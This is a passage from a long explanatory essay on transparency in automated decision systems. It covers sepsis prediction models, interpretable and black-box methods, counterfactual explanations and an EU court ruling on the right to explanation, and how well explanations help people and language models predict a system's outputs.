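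*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. A nurse looking at the scores could hardly have anticipated these differences.

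### The second version

Those results concern the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a replacement in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The replacement adds up the results of many decision trees, as the Rotterdam fraud score did, and each hospital system retrains it on its own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

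It still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals can mute repeated alerts, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The researchers also had to leave out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site because those patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the scores are unreliable without one.

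Retraining has made the scores harder to interpret across hospitals. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert at the first two but not at the others. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis.

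Doctors at Wong's four sites could see the alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. This could have made the model look better than it was. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The model still did well, but its AUC varied with the definition of sepsis. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.89 under the 2016 definition, 0.94 under the definition based on SIRS, and 0.85 under one that American health authorities use to track sepsis.

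Wong and colleagues note that newer sepsis tools such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch have higher reported accuracy. But these figures come from different patients, and *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such tools, warns that accuracy figures depend strongly on the share of patients with sepsis and the definition of a case.

### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Epic's predictions improved after it replaced a weighted sum with a large set of trees. But it also trained the second version on the 2016 clinical definition instead of billing codes, and let hospitals fit the model to their own patients. The improvement therefore doesn't show that users must give up transparency to get accuracy, though many people draw that conclusion from results like this. Wong and colleagues compared only the two versions that Epic had released. To learn how much the trees contributed, someone would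 have to train a weighted sum on the same records with the same definition.

The specialists who redefined sepsis made a cleaner comparison by testing several scores on the same patients with suspected infections. They measured how well each score ranked the patients by their risk of dying in hospital. One was a new score, qSOFA, which gives one point each for fast breathing, confusion and low blood pressure.

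| Score | What it requires | AUC outside intensive care | AUC in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | Three bedside signs and a blood count | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| qSOFA | Three bedside signs | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| SOFA | Grades for several organ systems, with laboratory tests | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Outside intensive care, a score that a nurse can work out in her head did as well as one that needs a laboratory. In intensive care it did clearly worse, probably because ventilators, sedatives and drugs that raise blood pressure alter the three signs it uses. So the cost of simplicity depended on the patients. (All three scores are readable, so the table can't show how any of them would compare with an opaque model. Wong and colleagues state that Epic's second version outperforms all three at predicting sepsis.)

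The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she called the trade-off a myth. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already represent something meaningful, such as age, income or number of arrests. She argued that simple methods often perform about as well as complicated ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns carefully.

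One of her examples is a rule for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Both are wrong in roughly a third of cases, but a defendant can check the short rule himself and see which facts about him it leaves out.

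Rudin also gave a reason to expect readable models of this quality. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. If that group is large and varied, it is likely to include at least one that people can follow. This doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a particular problem, and Rudin accepted that building one may take more work and more knowledge of the subject.

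The pneumonia research partly supports her view. The newer readable model reached an AUC of about 0.86, as high as the neural networks of the 1990s. Those networks had outperformed the simpler method that the researchers preferred at the time. Most of that gap came from the limits of the readable methods then available, although it had looked like a loss of accuracy that transparency required.

Simple rules work much less well on images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. A column for age in a table, by contrast, means the same thing in every row. In the 2012 ImageNet competition to name the objects in photographs, a neural network made errors on about 15 per cent of the pictures. The best rival system, which relied on visual features designed by people, made errors on about 26 per cent. Neural networks have dominated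 the field since.

Language is difficult for a similar reason. A short list of weighted words can catch a lot of junk mail, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. A program that only adds up the weights of single words may count "not" and "bad" against the phrase "not bad at all", which is praise. The systems that can translate a contract or answer questions about it are neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody has built a model small enough for a person to read that does these things nearly as well.

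For images, Rudin makes part of the network readable. She and her colleagues trained networks to identify birds by comparing patches of a new photograph with patches from the training pictures, such as the head of a particular species. The program can show the user which patches it matched, with a small loss of accuracy. A birdwatcher can object if it matched a branch instead of a beak. But a neural network still determines which patches count as similar, so the birdwatcher can't reliably predict what it will match in the next photograph.

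## How can users find out what an output depends on?

A loan officer who knows that the score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, and that a score of 50 or more means approval, can work out the program's answer for any applicant. Most people who get advice from a program can't do this, because the owner keeps the rule secret or because it has millions of parameters. They can still find out something about what an output depends on, but the method they use determines which what-if questions they can answer.

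### Reading the rule

If a model is short enough, the user can read it. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, trained a readable model to predict whether breast cancer patients would live at least five years after surgery. One of its main rules counts in favour of survival if the patient is at most 73 and has cancer in no more than four lymph nodes. A doctor can see that a 56-year-old patient with nine affected nodes would have satisfied the rule only with four or fewer.

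That answers the question for one rule, but the model adds up the votes of 20. A change in the number of nodes may switch several rules on or off, so the doctor has to combine all the votes to know the prediction. Readers can answer any what-if question about a model, forward or backward, by reading it, but only if they can put its parts together, as they can with the loan rule but not with the 500 trees in Rotterdam.

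### Changing one input at a time

A user who can rerun a program can change one fact in a file at a time, as the Lighthouse journalists did in Rotterdam. This method works on any program, however complicated, and shows exactly what the program outputs in each case tried.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 (in thousands) scores 44. Raising her income to 42 brings her score to 48, and lowering her debt to 11 instead brings it to 47. A tester who sees only the recommendation gets "refuse" both times and may conclude that changes this small make no difference. With both changes at once, she would have scored 51 and the program would have recommended approval.

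Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give an example with higher stakes, in which a program rejects a job applicant. It would still have rejected her if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but it would have offered an interview to a white man with the same record. A tester who changed only her race or only her sex would find no sign of discrimination. To rule it out for five characteristics, each with one alternative value, the tester would have to try 31 combinations. For ten characteristics, the number rises to 1,023.

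Changing one fact can also produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. The program will still return an output, but its training data included no one like this, so users may learn little from the output about how the program treats real applicants.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Instead of trying changes one by one, a user can make many at once and summarise the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME. It generates many altered versions of one input, runs the original model on all of them, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

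Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input, and the sum runs over all the altered inputs. π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making g complicated. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few inputs, and the user reads its weights as the explanation. For a picture, LIME hides patches instead of changing numbers, and the patches with the largest weights might be the snow behind a wolf.

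LIME estimates how much, and in which direction, small changes to this one case would move the output. If the loan program displays its scores, LIME will find weights of 2 for income and −3 for debt, because the program's rule is itself a weighted sum.

If the program displays only its recommendation, the simple model's weights depend on how far the altered applications are from the original. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all the altered applications are treated as equally close. With incomes from 39 to 41 and debts from 11 to 13, the highest score is 49, so the program refuses everyone and both weights are zero, as though neither income nor debt mattered. With incomes from 36 to 44 and debts from 8 to 16, the program approves 24 of the 81 applications, and the weights are about 0.07 for income and −0.12 for debt. By these weights, cutting debt by 1,000 is worth as much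 as earning about 1,600 more, close to the true figure of 1,500. But the same model would predict about 3.2 for someone with an income of 80, although the highest possible value is 1.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) criticises local models, which have to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the size of the region they cover. These models can give very different estimates of an input's importance, even when there is only one input, and may be arbitrarily wrong outside their region. Wachter and colleagues also doubted that anyone knew how to explain these limits to people without technical training.

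### Importance scores that change too easily

SHAP, another popular method, takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 11, and so scores 57. Our applicant scores 13 points less. SHAP attributes 10 of those points to her income, which is 5 below average, and 3 to her debt, which is 1 above. These figures correctly describe how she differs from the average, but not what she should do. Income accounts for most of the difference, yet she could reach the threshold with a smaller change in debt than in income.

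Such scores can also change when almost nothing else has. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue that a good explanation should barely change if someone adds a little noise to the input, includes the same information twice, retrains the model with little effect on its predictions, or uses slightly different data. For example, a weather model's explanation shouldn't depend on whether the input gives the temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit or both. They measure how much an explanation changes on average after small alterations like these and call this its drift.

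Sengupta and colleagues report large drifts for SHAP and other widely used methods. One of the drifts is negative, which is impossible under their own definition and is a reason for caution about their figures. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. If retraining barely changes the score but changes the reasons given for a refusal, an officer can't safely use those reasons to predict the next output. They also point out that stability isn't enough, since an explanation that gave the same weights for every applicant would have no drift but would be useless.

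### Intervening inside a network

Researchers with access to a neural network can also change its calculation partway through. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". When they replaced the patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The method shows what the output would have been if an intermediate result had been different, but few users have the access or the skill to try it. Even for the researchers, their way of tracing these steps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

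### What would have produced a different output?

An applicant who has been refused usually wants to know what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation gives this information without describing how the program works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed statements of the form "you scored 44 because your income was 40 and your debt 12; if your debt had been 10 and everything else the same, you would have scored 50". Ideally, the statement describes the smallest change that produces the desired output.

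To find it, they solve the problem

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, here an income of 40 and a debt of 12.
- x′ is the altered input that the search is looking for.
- f is the model, whose weights stay fixed.
- y′ is the desired output, here a score of 50.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and the altered input.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much it matters to reach the desired output.

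The calculation is similar to training, in which developers adjust a network's weights until its outputs for a fixed set of data are right. Here the computer adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone, so the same software can usually do both. The search starts with a modest λ and increases it until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose the distance is the change in income plus the change in debt, in thousands. With λ = 1, the best answer cuts the debt by 1.94 and gives a score of 49.83. The search stops a sixth of a point short of the target because any further change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 100 the score is 49.998, and as λ grows, the answer approaches a debt of 10.

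The applicant could also reach 50 by earning 3,000 more, but that is a distance of 3, while cutting the debt by 2,000 is a distance of 2. This comparison treats a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equal, although incomes may vary much more from person to person. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical person is from the median. If the deviation is 12 for income and 4 for debt, the distances are 3/12 = 0.25 and 2/4 = 0.5, and earning more becomes the smaller change.

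| How the search measures distance | Closest application that scores 50 |
|---|---|
| Add the changes, in thousands | Income 40, debt 10 |
| Divide each change by its typical spread, then add | Income 43, debt 12 |
| Square the changes, then add | Income 40.92, debt 10.62 |

All three answers are true of the same program and applicant. They differ only because each row uses a different measure of distance. Squaring counts one large change as a greater distance than two moderate ones, so the last answer changes both income and debt. The answers from the other measures change only one input, which makes them easier to explain and remember.

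Wachter and colleagues show the same effect with a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam result and race. They asked what changes would have given an average prediction to a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam result of 28. With plain squared distance, the grade average had to rise to 5.3, the exam result had to rise to 28.9, and the student had to be white. American grade averages normally end at about 4, so nobody could reach 5.3. With the measure they recommend, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam result rose to 33.5, but the student still had to be white.

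The search changed the race of every black student in the example, which shows that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, just as "a debt of 10 would have been enough" doesn't show that the program makes no use of income.

### True but impossible

The closest input that changes the output may not describe anything that could exist. When Wachter and colleagues let the search treat race as an ordinary number, it returned values such as −0.3, and they had to rerun it with only the two permitted values. With photographs, the same kind of search can find a change that people can barely see but that makes the program put the image in a completely different category. Such a counterfactual explains little to a person, and Wachter and colleagues considered their method unready for images.

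Even when a change is possible, a person may not be able to make it without changing other inputs too. The method treats the inputs as independent, so income can rise while debt stays the same. But if the applicant borrows another 1,000 for each extra 3,000 she earns, as in the earlier example, she gains only one point per extra thousand earned and must earn 6,000 more instead of 3,000 more. Her income would then be 46,000 and her debt 14,000, for a score of exactly 50.

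Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification because an accurate account of how people's circumstances affect one another is very hard to build, and because people can use the explanations to look for mistakes in their files, where a wrong digit in one field has no effect on the others. Their defense seems right for checking files, but not for advice. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues to base advice on the action that takes the least effort, counting all its effects, instead of on the closest input. Finding that action requires the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues hoped to do without.

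A counterfactual explanation also applies to very few cases. If a neighbour with an income of 38 heard that a debt of 10 was enough, he would be wrong to rely on it, because he would score 46. The applicant would also be wrong to rely on it if her income fell to 39 while she was paying off the debt, because she would then score 48.

### When the model changes

The bank may retrain its program while the applicant is paying down her debt. Suppose the new version multiplies debt by 3.1 instead of 3. Among the 80 applications with incomes from 36 to 45 and debts from 8 to 15, only five recommendations change, all from approval to refusal. Two of the five are for applications she was told would succeed. With an income of 40 and a debt of 10 she would now score 49, and with an income of 43 and a debt of 12 she would score 48.8.

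This happens because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, where even a slight shift in the rule can reverse the result. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often such reversals occur. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals with several methods, including the one above. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, for example by retraining it from a different random start, adding data or changing its size, and checked whether the counterfactuals still worked.

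After the networks were altered, counterfactuals from Wachter's method stayed valid in an average of only 52 per cent of cases on credit data released by FICO, and in 68 per cent on a breast cancer dataset, where the method did best. Yet the altered networks mostly agreed with the originals. Even the most disruptive change, retraining on a random resample of the same data, altered about 5 per cent of predictions across the four datasets.

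Some methods look for changes that will still work after the model is retrained. One of them, RobX, moves the altered input towards a real case that the model classifies favourably by a safe margin. Its counterfactuals almost always remained valid after retraining, but on the credit data they required changes more than twice as large. In the loan example, a debt of 9 would have been safe, since the new version gives it a score of 52.1, but the applicant would have had to pay off another 1,000.

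Larger changes don't always make a counterfactual more likely to stay valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba also tried using the nearest real case with a favourable prediction. On the credit data, this required changes almost as large as those of the sturdier methods, but the counterfactuals stayed valid only 83 per cent of the time. A method that protects against one kind of change to the model might not protect against another. One designed for small adjustments to a network's weights kept 94 per cent of its breast cancer counterfactuals valid after such adjustments, but only 11 per cent after retraining from a new random start.

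Rudin argues that many models fit the same data about equally well. If so, advice that is right for one of those models may be wrong for another. *ElliCE* (2026) describes a method of searching for changes that work for a whole group of such models. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a year, and so take on the risk itself.

Abeyrathna and colleagues let the user choose how confident the model should be in the new prediction. For the patient with nine affected lymph nodes, a counterfactual with a target of 50 per cent confidence had four nodes, and one with a target of 85 per cent had two. Their model varies its rules slightly from run to run, and the limit of four nodes has about a 22 per cent chance of tightening to three. The counterfactual with four nodes would then no longer satisfy the rule, but the one with two still would. Patients cannot choose how many nodes are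 affected, so this explains the prediction but does not offer advice. The researchers tested resistance to small random changes in the inputs, not to retraining, and used only ten cases from each of four datasets.

### Changing the input without changing the borrower

People who know what a program depends on can also exploit it, like the FICO applicants who ask for a higher credit limit. In the loan example, an applicant could ask her brother to take over 2,000 of her debt for a week, score 50, and take the debt back once she has the loan.

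Telling people what a program depends on can make it less reliable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants who really owe 10 repay, but only 70 of every 100 who owe 12. If 100 people from the second group move part of their debt to relatives so that they appear to owe 10, the program can't distinguish them from 100 people in the first group. It approves all 200, and 160 repay. The repayment rate among people with this score has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, although the rule is the same and everyone can still predict its recommendations.

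This isn't a reason to keep every rule secret. An applicant who really pays off 2,000 may well become a safer borrower, which also benefits the bank. The danger is greatest for inputs that people can easily change without changing what the input is supposed to measure. To do this, the applicant above needs a brother who can take on another 2,000 of debt. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are usually better placed to game inputs this way, which can widen existing inequalities.

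### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

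CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It gave her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

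CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose. His list included the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to release scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The judges then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

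The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The right exists mainly so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must provide the explanation even if its calculations are complicated.

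The Court suggested that the Viennese judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a request for transparency in the sense used here. The Court objected only to complex formulas. The loan rule is simple enough that anyone who can multiply could use it to answer more questions than any single counterfactual explanation covers.

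The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling partly vindicates Wachter and colleagues. In 2017, they argued that the GDPR created no legally binding right to an explanation of individual decisions, and recommended counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer anyway. The Court has now found a genuine right to an explanation in the regulation, but it has also suggested a way to satisfy that right that is close to their proposal.

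### Can people use such explanations to contest a decision?

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactual explanations do enough for the purpose the Court stressed. They call a decision contestable if the person affected gets information that gives her grounds to demand that it be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

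An applicant who wants a different result next time needs to know what she can change, such as her debt, but to contest a past decision she often needs to know about things she can't change, such as her race, sex or age. A program that searches for useful advice will normally leave these out. Giving advice also presupposes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should adapt to it, whereas a person contesting a decision thinks the company may have made a mistake.

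The company then has an interest in which of the many true explanations it reports. Suppose a rejected applicant named Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. An employer who tells him only about the experience tells the truth but hides his strongest ground for a complaint. Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the fact about race even if, by some measure of distance, a change of race is larger than an extra year of experience.

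Counterfactual explanations can also help someone show that a sound general pattern doesn't apply to him. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's program predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him good grounds to object if he knows enough about iron, fatigue and his illness to see the problem.

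Whether an explanation reveals an error in the data is a matter of luck. Suppose the bank's file gives our applicant's debt as 12 when she owes only 9. She will notice the mistake if the bank tells her that a debt of 10 would have been enough, but not if it tells her that an income of 43 would have been enough. Huang and Grote recommend simply letting people check their records. The Court of Justice treats this as a separate right under the GDPR, so CK can ask for her data as well as an explanation.

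The ruling leaves open who chooses the variations in the data. If the company does, it could satisfy the suggestion with one convenient example. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the program, so that Kenji could ask about race and Yaojun about diet. Since many people won't know what to ask, trained case workers would help them. This would also make it harder for a company to mislead people, because each answer is a specific claim that a court or regulator with access to the program could check by running it.

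The number of questions has to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. If the loan program displays its scores, someone can work out both of its weights from three well-chosen applications, which exposes the trade secret. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money and that better-informed applicants may find it easier to game the program. They leave open how much expense and gaming is acceptable. They also consider only fully automated decisions. When an officer makes the final decision, the applicant may need to know both what the score depended on and how the officer interpreted it.

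## Do explanations help users predict what a system will do?

An explanation can be true and still teach a user very little. A loan officer who hears that a debt of 10 would have changed the decision knows what the program would do with one altered application, but she may draw the wrong conclusion about the next application. Experimenters test how much people learn from explanations by asking them to predict a system's outputs, and they measure simulatability by counting how often the predictions are right. The test works on any system the experimenters can run, including language models, which can write explanations of their own answers.

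### Predicting the same output twice

In its usual form, the test has four steps.

1. The observer sees an input and the system's output, such as an application with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, for which the program recommended refusal.
2. She sees a changed input, such as an income of 42 and a debt of 10, and predicts the output.
3. She reads an explanation of the original output and predicts again.
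4. The tester runs the system on the changed input and checks both predictions.

After many rounds, the tester calculates how much the explanations helped:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

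The result is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change overall accuracy, and negative if they lower it.

An officer who predicts "refuse" for all 80 applications with incomes from 36 to 45 and debts from 8 to 15 gets 50 right, or 62.5 per cent. She then hears that the original applicant would have been approved with a debt of 10. If she concludes that the program approves everyone who owes 10 or less and refuses everyone else, she gets 64 right, or 80 per cent. The gain is 0.175, and the normalised gain is 0.175 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.47, which means her mistakes have fallen by nearly half, from 30 to 16.

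The first round of predictions matters because a tester who recorded only the 64 right answers might credit the explanation with all of them.

The test can also distinguish between explanations that are equally true. Suppose the officer hears instead that an income of 43 would have been enough, and concludes that the program approves everyone who earns at least that much. She gets only 58 right, which is a normalised gain of about 0.27.

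Normalising helps testers compare easy and hard sets of inputs. An explanation that raises observers' accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves their mistakes, as does one that raises it from 50 to 75, so both have a normalised gain of 0.5. But the figure becomes erratic when observers already do very well without an explanation. If their baseline is 98 per cent, one more right answer in a hundred also produces a gain of 0.5.

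### Studies with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran some of the first careful tests of this kind. People predicted the outputs of models that classified text and tables, with and without explanations from methods such as LIME. The explanations clearly helped in only a few cases, and people's ratings of them didn't predict which ones helped. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had observers read a language model's explanation of one answer and try to infer its answers to related questions. The observers made no predictions without an explanation, so the results couldn't show how much the explanations helped.

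Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single one. In the loan example, such an explanation might be that any debt from 5 to 10 would have led to approval. The researchers hoped people would learn more about how the model behaves from a range.

In one study, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanations, and the others got importance scores, single counterfactuals or ranges. In the first round, participants saw a description of each house, the model's predicted price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The people who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation.

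Röber and colleagues count more accurate estimates of house prices as better understanding of the model. But someone could estimate a house's price well without being able to predict the model's figure, perhaps because she has worked out when to adjust that figure.

The second round tested that ability by showing participants new houses, without the model's prediction or an explanation, and asking them to guess both the true price and the model's prediction. None of the explanations led to significantly better guesses of either. With 236 people divided among four groups, the study could have missed a small effect, but it gives no good evidence that people learned to anticipate the model. The paper also calls ranges superior to the other explanations, but their only significant advantage was over no explanation.

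Researchers who propose new counterfactual explanation methods seldom test whether the explanations help users predict what a system will do. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing these methods included any evaluation with users. Most rely on metrics a computer can calculate, such as how many inputs the explanation changes and by how much.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as whether they were understandable, plausible and detailed enough. The metrics generally matched the ratings only weakly, and the relationships differed between the three topics. Combining more metrics didn't reliably improve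 predictions of the ratings, and often made the predictions worse.

With only 25 to 30 explanations on each subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a metric would need a strong relationship with people's ratings to replace them. The ratings don't show whether the explanations helped people predict anything, because Liedeker and colleagues only asked people what they thought of the explanations. Hase and Bansal had found that people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them predict the system.

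### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give an explanation in ordinary sentences, either by writing out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards. Either kind may sound convincing without being faithful, meaning that it may not state what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation could still help people predict what the model will do, and that is easier to test than faithfulness.

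*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers. Observers then predicted how the model would answer a changed question. Some changed questions replaced "all" with "some" or added a fact before the question, and language models wrote others from scratch.

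Most of the observers were language models too. Step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 15. Justifications written afterwards helped about as much.

The researchers also had 28 people read explanations from GPT-4, by then an old model. The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Answering the same question a second time may have caused part of this increase, but most of it had no matching improvement in accuracy.

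Participants also wrote down how they had reached their predictions. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One person read that a school lunch programme serves only eligible pupils, and inferred that the model would answer that few American pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed. Explanations could also distract people. After reading one that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly inferred that the model would answer that police work is dangerous.

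It is unclear why the AI judges gained so much more than the people. The AI judges could decline to predict, and some had fewer than half the answers right before they saw an explanation, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. An explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. The AI judge and the human participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 per cent.

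### Better predictions for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test with AI observers. They studied 18 language models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, as well as smaller models that anyone can download. The tasks came from seven tables of data. One task was to decide from a short description of a patient whether he had heart disease, and another was to predict from a description of an employee whether she would soon leave the company. A third presented moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

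The changed input was another real entry from the same table that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. There were 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, and five language models acted as observers.

Explanations improved observers' predictions for all 18 models. The average gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across models, and the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. For the models with the highest normalised gains, explanations removed about a third of the observers' mistakes. Explanations helped most on diabetes, with a normalised gain of 42.8 per cent, and least on the moral dilemmas, with 6 per cent.

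More capable models didn't always write more useful explanations. Among the six models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the gain from explanations rose steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

Even a perfect explanation wouldn't allow perfect predictions, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated the effect of this randomness for two of the models by running them many times. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent. Observers who read its explanations reached 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of their shortfall from perfect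 prediction.

### Does the model know something about itself?

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, an observer who reads that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease may better predict the answers of any model that knows some medicine. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question.

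Explanations borrowed from other models helped almost as much as a model's own. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones. In the other four families the difference was smaller, between 1.7 and 3 percentage points, but a model's own explanations always did better, even when the borrowed ones came from stronger models.

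The researchers take this as evidence that the models know something about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. This knowledge could come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, which another model wouldn't have seen. But Google's Gemma 3 models also had a small advantage, and they don't write such reasoning.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. They trained each model once on data about its own behaviour and once on data about the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data.

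The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one compared written explanations and the other compared trained predictions on a different task. It is unclear whether language models have useful self-knowledge. But even in the study that suggests they do, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

A sensible explanation may help users least when a model behaves oddly, which is when they most need a warning. A sensible explanation of heart disease will help an observer predict a model that reasons sensibly about heart disease. But if the model relies on an irrelevant detail of how someone wrote the patient's description, the same explanation may lead her to expect the medically reasonable answer.

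### One sentence helps more than one word

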